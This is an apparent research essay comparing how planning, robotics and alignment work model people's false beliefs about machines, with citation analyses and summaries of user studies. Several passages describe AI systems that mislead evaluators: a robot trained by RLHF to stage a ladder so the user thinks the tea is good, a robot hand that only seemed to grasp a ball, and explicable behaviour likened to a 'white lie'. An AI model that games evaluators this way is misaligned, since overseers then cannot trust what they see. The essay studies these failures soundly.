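A user asks a robot for tea, wants good leaves but doesn't say so, and advises the robot to climb a ladder that it cannot climb. Planning researchers describe the mistake about the ladder as a difference between two models, because climbing is an action in P, the person's model of the robot, but not in R, the robot's own model. The stated goal Gᴴ is that tea has been made, and the true goal G* is that tea has been made from good leaves. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if some plan that works in R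 achieves Gᴴ but not G*, such as making tea from poor leaves.

The user's beliefs come in when the robot interprets the advice. If the robot simulates the advice in P, the final state should contain everything the user wants:

Gᴴ ⊆ G* ⊆ the result of the advice in P.

To decide which facts to ask about, the software gives each fact *f* in that final state a weight of exp(−β|C − C_f|), where C is the cost of the advice and C_f is the cost of the cheapest plan in P that makes tea and achieves *f*. Suppose β is 1, the advice takes seven actions, and six would be enough to make tea from the poor leaves and put a ladder by the cupboard. The ladder's position then gets a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37. Having good leaves and having climbed the ladder both need all seven actions, so both get a weight of 1 and the robot has to ask. In ten runs on this example, the software asked an average of 4.2 questions.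 This version captures the false belief and uses it, but assumes that the robot knows P and that the user cares only about the final state.

In research on legible motion, the user would be watching from the doorway. Suppose the robot has a long arm that can reach the good leaves, and it drives straight to the cupboard. Someone who knew about the arm would think that either kind of leaves was equally likely. The user thinks the robot needs the ladder for the good ones, so it would have to turn back. If that detour adds 2 to the cost of getting good leaves and nothing to the cost of getting poor ones, the legibility formula gives the good leaves a probability of

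exp(−2) / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.12.

The robot is taking its shortest route to the good leaves, but the user is fairly sure it's about to use the bad ones. The formula captures this only if the planner has access to the costs the user has in mind. It also leaves out what the user wants, because the robot's goal is already fixed.

In imitation learning, the user would climb the ladder while the robot watched. The function *f*, which describes how the user's body moves, allows climbing, but the robot's function *f̂* does not. If the distance measure *d* compares the heights of their hands, the robot stretches out its arm. If *d* compares their feet, no movement the robot can make comes close. This version captures the difference between the two bodies, but the user is no longer mistaken, because people can climb ladders.

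Alignment researchers would ask the user to grade the result. Suppose good tea is worth 10 and poor tea 0, and the user sees the cup and the kitchen but hasn't tasted the tea. Because they think good leaves require a ladder, they are 90% sure the tea is good if the ladder is out and 10% sure if it isn't. These probabilities are two rows of the belief matrix **B**. A robot that used its long arm to get the good leaves scores 1, and a robot that put the ladder out and used the poor leaves scores 9. Standard RLHF would train the robot to put the ladder out and give it no reason to use good leaves.

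A training program given **B** could divide the 8-point gap between the scores by 0.8 to find that good tea is worth 10 more than poor tea. But **B** does not record why the user associates ladders with good tea. If the user learns that the robot can't climb, a planner has to change one action in P, whereas the training program has to re-estimate every row that the ladder affects.

### Four overlapping words

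Even researchers studying robots that people watch used terms inconsistently. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) reviewed work on "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" planning and found that the terms had "overlapping, and sometimes conflicting, semantics". Most of the team belonged to the Arizona group that had introduced explicability, so they were partly criticising their own work.

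The review classifies a robot's behaviour by how an observer could imagine the robot finishing what it has started. Behaviour is explicable if it fits a plan that the observer would expect for a known goal. It is predictable if the goal is known and few ways of reaching it remain. It is legible if few possible goals remain, and the review treats "transparent" as a synonym for "legible".

The review illustrates the differences with a robot that crosses a grid and can't move backwards:

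- **Legibility.** There are three possible goals. A legible path soon rules out two of them, while another path leaves all three open in its early stages.
- **Explicability.** There is one goal, and the observer expects the robot to go straight to it. The robot may prefer a roundabout path because its arm sticks out and could hit a wall, but an observer who doesn't know this will think the path is inefficient.
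- **Predictability.** Several paths to one goal are equally short, so all of them are explicable. Only one has a first move that leaves a single way to finish, and that path is the predictable one.

A plan can be explicable without being predictable. The reverse can also happen while a robot is moving, because an odd first step may leave only one way to continue.

These definitions do not match earlier usage. Motion that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had called predictable is explicable in the taxonomy. Zhang and colleagues had used "explicability" and "predictability" for two measures that served the same purpose. They had also asked people to say which task each step of a plan belonged to, but Chakraborti and colleagues objected that someone may be able to say what a step is for without having expected it.

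The review also found that expectations are hard to separate from preferences. If a robot doesn't vacuum while people are asleep, its behavior may match their wish for quiet or their belief that nobody would design a robot to vacuum at night. People who are asked to label plans as expected may instead label the ones they like, and Chakraborti and colleagues thought two of their group's own experiments might have this problem. This matters for any comparison with alignment research, because RLHF is meant to learn preferences and explicable planning is meant to learn expectations, yet the same people's answers could be used as data for either.

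### Attempts at a common framework

In 2020, Sreedharan and colleagues used a Bayesian account to define explicability, legibility and predictability as probabilities that a single observer assigns. The observer considers several models of the robot, plus an "unknown" model for the possibility that none of them is right. Explicability is the total probability of every model except the unknown one after the observer has seen the behaviour. Legibility is the probability of the models that have the robot's true goal, and predictability is the probability of the way the robot will actually finish.

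Suppose an office robot is fetching coffee. An observer starts with a probability of 0.45 that it is fetching coffee, 0.45 that it is fetching mail and 0.10 for the unknown model, which gives each path a probability of 0.01.

| Path | Probability if fetching coffee | Probability if fetching mail | Explicability | Legibility | Legibility without the unknown model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits both errands | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
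| Suits only coffee | 0.2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Long detour that rules out mail | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |

Legibility cannot exceed explicability here, because the models with the true goal are a subset of the known models. In an online study, 30 participants saw the robot take a detour that made it impossible to fetch the mail, and 27 of them thought its goal was neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw a more direct path, 28 correctly answered coffee. The instructions had mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the picture included a plant and a trash can, so the results describe people who already have reason to doubt their list of goals.

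The older definition of explicability is a special case of the Bayesian one. If the observer has only one known model, and thinks the robot is exponentially less likely to choose plans with higher costs, explicability ranks plans by how far their cost exceeds that of the best plan. The Bayesian definition also leads to a new prediction, that a poor plan will surprise people more if there were many better ones. In a test with 22 people, average surprise was 8.2 out of 10 on a map with more good alternatives and 7.6 on one with fewer, which is a small difference in a small sample (p = 0.04).

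*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) covers a wider range of research. It gives the person and the machine three models each, one of the whole task, one of themselves and one of the other. The true task is a further model that neither of them knows. The framework distinguishes behaviour that communicates a model from behaviour that follows one. Explanations and legible motion communicate, since they change the person's model of the robot, while explicable planning follows that model. The framework also includes advice like the user's ladder plan, as information that a person chooses using their model of the machine.

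Zahedi and colleagues place almost no restrictions on a model's content or form. This lets them classify papers on subjects as different as crowdsourcing and robot motion, but it also means that two theories can share a place in the framework while agreeing on little.

### Three ways of inferring a goal

Research on inferring goals from behaviour is a clearer example of several fields studying the same thing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, required the observed behaviour to be optimal under the inferred reward function. They suggested choosing, from the many functions that usually fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

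*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) starts with a list of possible goals and keeps each goal for which some optimal plan includes the observed actions. In its example, someone rearranges lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", each of which takes at least 14 moves. After three observed moves, only "tray" has a 14-move plan that includes them all.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, were studying how people infer goals. Their model assumes that an agent usually chooses efficient actions, and uses Bayes' rule:

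P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The model's predictions were compared with the judgements of 16 people who watched dots move through mazes. When a dot went around a wall that had a gap in it, people thought it less likely that the dot's goal was directly beyond the gap. The model predicted this, because an efficient agent with that goal would have gone through the gap.

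These methods give different kinds of answer, but under simple assumptions the answers agree. Suppose the observer sees every action, nothing happens by chance, and the only possible reward functions give a negative reward for each step until the agent reaches some goal. Ng and Russell's condition, applied to the observed path, then selects the same goals as Ramírez and Geffner's method. Baker and colleagues use a parameter for how reliably the agent chooses the best action. As this parameter grows without limit, the goals whose probability does not fall to zero are those same goals.

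The researchers noticed the similarity themselves. Baker and colleagues described their approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* (2011), Ramírez and Geffner presented their own earlier method and Baker's as two recent formulations of plan recognition.

None of these methods allows for the mistake in the tea example. Baker and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs match its environment, although they also sketch a version without that assumption. In the 2011 paper, the agent may be unsure which drawer holds an object, but the observer knows the agent's probabilities and everything else about its model except the goal. If a robot applied plan recognition to the user's advice using R, it would find no goal, because no plan in R includes climbing a ladder. If it used P instead, good leaves would be a plausible goal. Mechergui and Sreedharan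 essentially do this, using a cost comparison adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010).

### One idea or several

The theories in the comparison table have a lot in common. They all treat it as a mistake to assume that the person shares the machine's model. The remedy is to keep a second model for the person, suppose that they act sensibly according to it, and calculate what follows. The calculation can run forwards, to predict what will surprise someone, or backwards, to work out what they meant. Much of the mathematics is also the same, because many of the theories assume that the probability of someone choosing an option rises exponentially with how good it looks to them.

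Some of the proposals are almost interchangeable. Lang and Forré describe a simulated robot hand that stopped in front of a ball. Evaluators watching the video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball and gave it good marks. Lang and Forré would treat those marks as praise for grasping, which is what the evaluators believed they had seen. Mechergui and Sreedharan treat the ladder advice as a request for the outcome the user imagined. Both proposals interpret what a person said according to what that person believed. One can also derive **B** from P in the tea example, because a user who believes that good leaves require a ladder and sees no ladder will conclude that the tea is poor.

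The case that these are different problems is equally good. The shared formula for choices is weak evidence that they are the same, because the formula is standard. Lang and colleagues trace it partly to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. **B** can also be derived from P, but not the reverse. A user who gives low marks when the ladder is not out may think that the robot can't reach the good leaves or that it prefers the poor ones, and **B** could be the same either way. An accurate P may not help with what **B** describes, either. Someone who knows exactly what an installation program can do may still be unable to tell whether it hid an error this time.

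Researchers also disagree about whether a machine should act in line with a false belief. Suppose the user expects the ladder plan, and the robot puts the ladder out but makes tea from the poor leaves. If the robot's goal is only to make tea, putting the ladder out makes its plan more explicable. Under Lang and colleagues' definitions, the same behaviour is a failure because it inflates the user's opinion of the tea. Sreedharan and colleagues wrote that one could call explicable behaviour a white lie when the person's model of the robot is wrong.

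The goal-inference methods suggest a stricter test, which is whether each definition can be derived from the other under stated assumptions. Several pairs from different fields pass:

- **Predictable motion and explicable plans.** Both compare behaviour with what an observer expects for a known goal, and they agree if the measure of distance is extra cost.
- **Reddy, Dragan and Levine's T̃ and the action effects in P.** Both describe what a person thinks the machine's actions do.
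- **Inverse reward design and the starting facts in P.** An engineer who never thinks of lava and a supervisor who doesn't know about rubble are wrong in the same way about where the robot will be planning.
- **Leonardo's records and the belief matrix.** Both describe what a person concludes about events they could not fully see, although Leonardo keeps one version of events and **B** gives a probability to each. The Toulouse planner's example of salt added while a partner is out of the room belongs here too.

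P, the best-known belief model in planning, and **B**, the best-known in alignment, both fail the test. The closest match to **B** comes from robotics research in Toulouse. The definitions therefore differ mainly in whether the beliefs are about how a machine will act or about what has already happened, and researchers in more than one field have studied each kind. Assistance games fit neither group because the person in them has no false beliefs.

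The correspondence problem is the weakest case. It resembles the tea example because the user's mistake there is about the robot's body, but its equations describe only the teacher's and robot's bodies, not anyone's beliefs about them. Adding the teacher's beliefs about how the robot moves would make it close to Reddy, Dragan and Levine's problem.

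## Who cites whom

A paper's reference list gives some evidence of whether its writers had read an earlier, similar theory, while comparing definitions shows only how close the two theories are. The list also shows which other research they thought their work belonged with.

Five papers are worth comparing because each models what a person believes about a machine and could have cited similar work in another field. Three are by planning researchers. Chakraborti and colleagues wrote the 2017 paper on model reconciliation, and Mechergui and Sreedharan wrote both *Goal Alignment*, which has circulated since 2023 and is the source of the tea example, and its 2024 sequel about reward functions, *Expectation Alignment*. The other two are the alignment papers on evaluators' beliefs, one by Lang and colleagues and one by Lang and Forré.

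The table covers every entry in the five lists. It sorts works by subject, wherever they appeared.

| Paper | Works cited | Planning research on people's models of machines | Robotics research on readable motion, imitation or control | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reconciliation (Chakraborti and colleagues) | 24 | Two papers on explicability | None | None |
| *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan) | 40 | Seven works | None | Assistance games, inverse reward design and at least six others |
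| *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan) | 38 | Three works | Reddy, Dragan and Levine's paper, and two surveys of imitation learning | Assistance games, inverse reward design and others |
| Belief matrix (Lang and colleagues) | 57 | None | None | Assistance games and many others |
| Feature beliefs (Lang and Forré) | 70 | None | None | Assistance games and many others |

Mechergui and Sreedharan cite alignment research in both their papers, but neither of the alignment papers cites planning research on what people believe about machines. None of the five is a robotics paper, so the table cannot show how often roboticists cite the other two fields.

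*Goal Alignment* cites Zhang and colleagues' 2017 paper on explicability, from the International Conference on Robotics and Automation, and a paper on "value alignment" by Jaime Fisac, Dragan and others, from a robotics research symposium. Sorting papers by venue instead of subject would count both as robotics and make planning research look better connected to robotics than it does here.

### The alignment papers

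Lang and Forré discuss related work under five headings: other ways of modelling people, deception by AI systems, finding out what a network knows, giving evaluators AI assistance, and training on feedback that is easy to give or imperfect. Planning research would fit under the first, but the seven works covered there are all about assistance or how people choose what feedback to give. Lang and Forré say their paper differs because it models people's beliefs about an AI system's behaviour rather than people's actions or choices. This is a fair contrast with most of the seven, but planning researchers had by then been modelling people's beliefs about machines for eight years.

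Two of the seven are fairly close to planning research. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), by Alan Fern and others, appeared in a general AI journal that also publishes planning research. A 2024 paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan and others uses "inverse planning" to follow instructions, and Joshua Tenenbaum co-wrote both that paper and the 2009 paper on action understanding as inverse planning. But Lang and Forré cite the 2014 and 2024 papers as examples of assistance problems, not for anything about what a person believes about the machine.

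Lang and colleagues cite two sources from alignment research that give some idea of where their problem came from. They say a 2017 OpenAI post, in which evaluators misjudged a simulated robot hand, briefly mentioned the difficulty of interpreting observations. They then turn to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

Lang and colleagues also cite a robotics conference paper on inferring how people respond to risk, along with Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's work on "ignorant, inconsistent agents", as evidence that people do not choose in the way the standard formula assumes. Evans and colleagues had also modelled people with false beliefs, which is much closer to what Lang and colleagues were doing, but they are not cited for that. Counting citations would miss this, because a reference list doesn't show which of a paper's ideas later authors used.

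Only 3 of the 70 works in Lang and Forré's list date from before 2016, so a robotics paper from 2009 or 2013 had little chance of appearing, whatever its subject. Their age may explain why Leonardo and legible motion are missing, but it doesn't explain the absence of model reconciliation, which dates from 2017, or of *Goal Alignment*.

### The planning papers

The reference list in the 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues is the shortest of the five. The entries closest to robotics concern robots that explain themselves. One is Pat Langley's paper on "explainable agency" in human-robot interaction, and another is a paper by Vittorio Perera and others on robots that describe in words what they do. The list includes nothing on legible motion, although Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had published their paper on it four years earlier.

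The lack of alignment research in that list means less, because assistance games had only appeared the year before, and inverse reward design and the work by Reddy, Dragan and Levine came later. Chakraborti and colleagues do cite Stuart Russell, a co-author of the assistance-game paper, but only for the definition of a planning problem in the standard AI textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig.

The gap in robotics soon closed. Three of the four people who wrote the 2017 paper also worked on the 2018 review of "explicable", "legible" and "predictable" behaviour, in which Chakraborti and colleagues repeatedly cite Dragan's work. They express the 2013 legibility paper's ideas in their own notation and describe its model of the observer as implicit. They also cite a 2015 study by Dragan and others as evidence that legible behaviour is more useful than predictable behaviour when people and robots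 work together.

In the review, Chakraborti and colleagues write that, to be understood, a machine must account for the observer's model and how it differs from the machine's own. They cite one paper by Chakraborti's group and one by Dragan for this idea. Bikard uses joint citations like this to find simultaneous discoveries. One joint citation is weak evidence of a simultaneous discovery, but it does show that by 2018 the planning group saw the roboticists as working on the same problem.

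*Goal Alignment* cites research on both value alignment and human-aware planning, which Mechergui and Sreedharan describe as "currently disparate research areas" that their paper connects. Its reference list contains seven works that Kambhampati or Sreedharan wrote or co-wrote, and at least eight from alignment research, including general-audience books by Russell and by Brian Christian.

The list surprisingly omits 2018 work by Reddy, Dragan and Levine. Mechergui and Sreedharan call their algorithm the first of its kind because it can use information that a person gave while holding false beliefs about the machine. Reddy, Dragan and Levine had already done something similar when they worked out what people wanted from the way they misused a set of controls. The claim to be first is defensible if taken narrowly, since only the later method asks the person questions, but the comparison was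 an obvious one to make.

Mechergui and Sreedharan do cite the 2018 paper in *Expectation Alignment*, as a possible way to learn the person's model of the robot. In the same sentence they suggest a 2020 paper by Gong and Yu Zhang about learning rewards from people with "biased beliefs about domain dynamics". So a group that included an alignment researcher and, two years later, Zhang, the planning researcher who had introduced explicability at Arizona State, both studied what happens when people misunderstand how a machine's actions work. The joint citation shows that Mechergui and Sreedharan thought the two methods could do the same job. It doesn't show that Gong and Zhang developed theirs independently, and they may well have built on the 2018 paper.

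*Expectation Alignment* also criticises alignment research, which suggests a closer reading than a passing citation would. Suppose a supervisor has mixed up two switches, one leading to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward function that produces the right behaviour in the supervisor's model will produce the wrong behaviour in the robot's. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that methods such as inverse reward design, which look for a single reward function that suits both models, cannot work in general. They also compare their algorithm with a modified version of inverse reward design.

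### References in common

Two papers that do not cite each other may still draw on the same sources. The number of works they both cite, called bibliographic coupling, gives another estimate of how far apart they are.

| | *Goal Alignment* | *Expectation Alignment* | Belief matrix | Feature beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model reconciliation** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ***Goal Alignment*** | | 6 | 2 | 3 |
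| ***Expectation Alignment*** | | | 3 | 2 |
| **Belief matrix** | | | | 22 |

The two alignment papers share 22 references. Leon Lang is the first author of both, so some of this overlap reflects one person's reading. The two papers by Mechergui and Sreedharan also have the same authors, but they share only six references because they cover different kinds of planning problem, which require different technical sources.

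Each of the two alignment papers shares at most three references with either of Mechergui and Sreedharan's two. All four cite the 2016 paper on assistance games and a 2020 paper by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Dragan, which treats many kinds of human feedback as choices that reveal what a person wants. *Goal Alignment* and Lang and Forré's paper also both cite a 2018 research agenda by Jan Leike and others. *Expectation Alignment* and the paper by Lang and colleagues both cite a paper by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning.

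These four shared works all come from alignment research or close to it. They are shared because planning researchers cited alignment research, and none of the four contains anything either field would need to model what a person believes about a machine. *Goal Alignment* cites Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee study, and *Expectation Alignment* cites a psychology paper on how people keep track of others' beliefs. Neither alignment reference list includes comparable work on theory of mind.

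Papers that share a source can also use it differently. Lang and colleagues fit their belief matrix into the general framework of the 2020 paper by Jeon, Milli and Dragan. The matrix links what the evaluator sees to what they think they are choosing. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest the 2020 paper's model of noisy choice as one way to describe how people predict what a robot will do. The first use concerns what has already happened and the second concerns what a robot will do, which is also how the two fields' definitions differ.

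### Researchers who cross between fields

However, several of the papers share an author. Anca Dragan co-wrote the 2013 paper on legible motion, the assistance-game paper, *Inverse Reward Design*, the 2018 paper on people's beliefs about controls, the 2020 paper on feedback as choice and the belief-matrix paper. According to the belief-matrix paper's statement of contributions, Dragan and Russell advised the project, while Lang, Davis Foote and Scott Emmons did the core research.

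Robotics and alignment were therefore never entirely separate, because Dragan had modelled what observers believe about a robot's goal, what operators believe about its controls and what evaluators believe about its behaviour. The two works that appear in all four of the later lists are also hers.

Links between planning and alignment are harder to find, but they exist:

- **Alan Fern.** Both alignment papers cite Fern's work on assistance. *Goal Alignment* cites a 2012 paper by Fern and others on learning from people's preferences between sequences of behaviour, an approach close to RLHF. *Expectation Alignment* cites a 2008 planning paper that Fern wrote with Kambhampati and two others. An author whom Lang and colleagues cite had therefore worked with the head of the Arizona group nine years before model reconciliation.
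- **Sheila McIlraith.** The 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues cites McIlraith's work on which explanations to prefer. *Expectation Alignment* cites later papers by McIlraith and others on planning that avoids side effects. One of these, from 2023, deals with "epistemic" side effects and calls them an AI safety problem in its title.
- **Yu Zhang.** Zhang's work runs from explicable planning, presented at a robotics conference, to the 2020 paper on learning rewards from people with biased beliefs.
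- **Sarath Sreedharan.** Sreedharan co-wrote the model reconciliation paper as a student and later co-wrote both of the papers that connect planning with alignment.

Planning researchers were interested in safety well before this. *Expectation Alignment* cites a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, "The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)", as an early example of work on limiting what a machine may change while pursuing a goal.

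None of these people, however, connects the planners' model of the robot with the alignment researchers' model of the evaluator. Dragan links robotics to alignment, and Sreedharan links planning to alignment research on misspecified objectives. *Expectation Alignment* and the belief-matrix paper do not cite each other, but this means little because both date from 2024.

### Larger counts

Five papers are a small and deliberately chosen sample. The closest thing to a larger count is the review by Tulli and colleagues. They searched a database for computer science papers that included "human", a term such as "aware", "compatible", "modeling" or "theory of mind", and the word "plan", and found 312. They kept 66 after reading titles, abstracts and full texts, then narrowed these to the 46 that at least two reviewers considered relevant.

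All 46 papers in the review came from AAAI, IJCAI, ECAI and ICAPS, three general AI conferences and one on planning. The papers on assistance games, inverse reward design and the belief matrix all appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, so the search would have excluded them even if they had fallen within its date range. Requiring the word "plan" probably also excluded papers that used the terms "policy" and "reward" instead. The review is therefore weak evidence about alignment research, and it didn't count citations.

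Tulli and colleagues found that model reconciliation was a popular way of generating explanations. Alignment seems to have had little presence in that literature. They say only that some approaches may address value alignment indirectly, and they cite three papers.

A far larger study, *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examined collaboration across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between them.

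This evidence is indirect at best. Roytburg and Miller compared safety with ethics and did not set out to separate planning or human-robot interaction, so a project by an alignment researcher and a planning researcher could count as a collaboration within the safety camp. The study also measured co-authorship, and people can read and cite researchers they have never written with. Its most relevant result is probably that only a few papers connected the two camps. The links between robotics and alignment described above also depend heavily on a few people, especially Dragan, but five papers are too few to show whether this is typical.

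### What a missing citation can show

The empty cells in the first table may mean that Lang and his co-authors did not know about planning research on mental models. How strongly they support this conclusion depends on how often researchers cite relevant work that they know.

Suppose authors who know a relevant work cite it with probability *c*, and authors who don't know it never cite it. If knowing and not knowing seemed equally likely beforehand, then after finding no citation the probability that they knew the work is

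(1 − *c*) / (2 − *c*).

If there is a 50% chance that researchers knew a relevant paper, and they cite 90% of the relevant work they know, a missing citation lowers that chance to about 9%. If they cite only half of the relevant work they know, the chance is still 33%.

The paper by Lang and colleagues allows a rough check on *c*, because one of its authors, Dragan, had co-written the relevant papers on legible motion, assistance games, inverse reward design and people's beliefs about controls. The reference list contains only the one on assistance games, which would make *c* about a quarter. At that value, a missing citation only lowers the probability that the authors knew a work from 50% to 43%.

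Four works are far too few for a reliable estimate. Dragan was an adviser and may not have chosen the references, and legible motion is only distantly related to grading software. The absence of inverse reward design is harder to explain this way, because it is a closely related alignment paper that Dragan and Russell co-wrote. Since Lang and colleagues left out a paper that two of them had co-written, the absence of a paper from another field is weak evidence of what they had read.

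Several missing citations are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. If *c* is a quarter, two independent omissions would reduce the probability from 50% to 36%. The omissions by Lang and colleagues and by Lang and Forré are not independent, because Lang wrote most of the later paper and could have started from the earlier paper's reference list. Together they count for more than one omission but less than two.

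The 2017 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues has the same problem. Its reference list leaves out work on legible motion, but the review that three of its authors worked on the next year discusses it at length. They may have discovered the work in between, or already known about it and seen no need to cite it in a paper about explanations.

The alignment researchers also describe where some of their ideas came from. Lang and colleagues report that Emmons and Foote conceived the project "in parallel", and that Lang then proposed a key change of direction. Lang and Forré thank five people for discussions that shaped their thinking about evaluators with limited abilities. Three of them co-wrote the belief-matrix paper, and the other two, Micah Carroll and Alex Cloud, co-wrote alignment papers that Lang and Forré cite. None of the five co-wrote the planning research on people's models of robots.

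This matters most for the belief matrix. The most similar earlier ideas are Leonardo's two sets of records and the Toulouse group's work on partners who miss part of what happened. Neither appears in either alignment reference list, and nothing in the acknowledgements suggests that anyone drew on them. But Dragan had been publishing on how people interpret robots since at least 2013 and may well have known about both, so the reference lists alone cannot show whether the belief matrix was a rediscovery.

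## Experiments that include or leave out the person's beliefs

The most direct way to test whether modelling a person's beliefs about a machine makes a practical difference would be to give people the same task twice, once with a machine that represents their beliefs and once with a machine that ignores them. Few researchers have done this with real people. Planning researchers and roboticists have mostly tested whether people respond to a robot as a theory predicts, while alignment researchers have mostly shown what goes wrong when nobody models the evaluator.

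### Working beside a robot

Roboticists first tested legible motion on people who only watched. In online video studies, Dragan and colleagues found support for their prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. A video study is an easy test, though, because the viewers have nothing else to do.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch ingredients from bins of the same colour. In the test order, the two possible cups stood close together. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and motion from a standard planner that only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

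People identified the cup 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants improved. The whole task was not reliably faster, partly because some participants guessed right early and then looked back at the robot to check. The standard planner did worst, but the researchers had generated several of its movements and chosen the least legible ones, so the size of that gap is a poor guide to how ordinary robots would do.

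Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they would have expected, and some called the more direct movement "inefficient". The researchers then showed videos to 16 other people, who did not have to guess the goal and pictured the movement before seeing it. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. Once a movement had been useful, people apparently came to think they had expected it. This is a warning for explicable planning, which depends on knowing what people expected *before* the robot moved.

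Later comparisons of straight, curved and legible movements have not settled which is best for people and robots working together. A robot can also keep its usual movements and let people get used to them. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa found that people predicted a robot's movements better after seeing examples, but the benefit depended on how natural the motion was.

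In their cross-training experiment, Nikolaidis and Shah studied people who learned about a robot by doing its job. They recruited 36 people at MIT to place screws for an industrial robot to drill, and started the robot with a policy that each person would not have chosen. One group swapped jobs with a virtual version of the robot during training. The other group kept the same job and rated each of the robot's actions good, neutral or bad. Afterwards, the drilling actions that participants said they wanted matched the robot's policy 96% of the time in the first group and 75% in the second. People who had swapped jobs also spent 41% less time waiting for the real robot, although this figure covers only the 20 participants who preferred the same way of working.

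These results could mean that swapping jobs corrected people's beliefs about the robot, or that the robot learned more from them. Someone who demonstrates the drilling shows the robot which action they want, whereas someone who gives it a bad mark only tells it that the last action was wrong. The two groups' robots also used different learning algorithms. The experiment did not measure what people thought the robot could do, so it cannot show whether their beliefs changed.

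### Explaining plans to people with the wrong map

Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation on people in two studies in 2018, using maps of a building after a disaster. In one, 22 students played the robot. For each of 12 planned routes, they saw the true map and a teammate's outdated map, and annotated the outdated map to convince the teammate that the route was the best one. Twelve students could use as many annotations as they liked, and they mostly corrected every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest set of corrections that made the route optimal, which is what the 2017 algorithm computes.

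The study was meant to find out whether people naturally explain plans this way, but that is hard to judge because the researchers told everyone to annotate a map and told the second group to be brief. The students' unprompted responses are more revealing. Many wrote extra comments, and they were less confident that map corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary. Some compared the cost of the route with that of a particular alternative. Others left out corrections that a teammate could infer by watching, since someone who sees a robot drive down a supposedly blocked corridor will realise that it is clear.

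In the other study, 27 people played the supervisor. They saw 12 maps, each with a route proposed by the robot, and judged whether the route was the best or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for explanations usually drew the right conclusion. On some maps, some participants received an incomplete explanation, which showed that the route would work but not that it was the best. These participants usually judged the route merely workable. This is the most convincing evidence, because it suggests that they reasoned from the corrected map, as the theory assumes, rather than accepting whatever explanation they got.

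The study also measured the tradeoff between explaining a plan and conforming to expectations. The robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed about 2.5 corrections. Plans that already looked optimal on the participant's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, and compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 with one correction. People asked for fewer explanations when a plan looked optimal on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of finding the best route unaided. The exact rates are doubtful because the reported counts add up to 447 plans, while 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324.

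A majority of participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but nobody worked with a robot that never explained itself, so practice alone might have had the same effect. The participants' false beliefs were also unusually easy to correct, because the researchers had supplied them as a map and warned that it might be wrong. A supervisor who has worked with a robot for a year and has firm views about what it can do may not give them up so readily. The theory also covers mistaken beliefs about the robot's actions or goals, but neither study examined those.

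Later planning research tested how to deliver explanations. In a simulated rover task, Zakershahrak and colleagues used NASA's standard mental workload questionnaire to compare explanations spread through a plan with other ways of giving them. People found the spread-out explanations less demanding and much preferred them.

### Inferring beliefs from mistakes at the controls

Chakraborti and colleagues knew what their participants believed because they had given them the maps. Reddy, Dragan and Levine wrote a program to infer beliefs from behaviour, and first tested it on simulated users so that they could check its answers. On a grid of 49 squares, one user confused the direction buttons in the same way everywhere, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Another confused them differently in different places. The program recovered the first user's beliefs far more easily, and its accuracy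 improved for both as they attempted more tasks. It also correctly identified the mistake of a third user, who kept swinging past the target because they thought the arrow keys set an object's speed, when the keys accelerated it.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine then ran inverse reinforcement learning with and without the inferred beliefs, using the same demonstrations by a simulated user whose buttons were scrambled. The version that treated the user as understanding the buttons failed to learn what the user wanted, while the version with the inferred beliefs learned it accurately. Another method, which estimated the user's wants and beliefs at the same time, beat random guessing but did much worse than inferring the beliefs first. The comparison isolates the value of modelling beliefs quite well, but the simulated user fitted the method's assumptions by acting almost perfectly on a consistent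 false belief, which real people rarely do.

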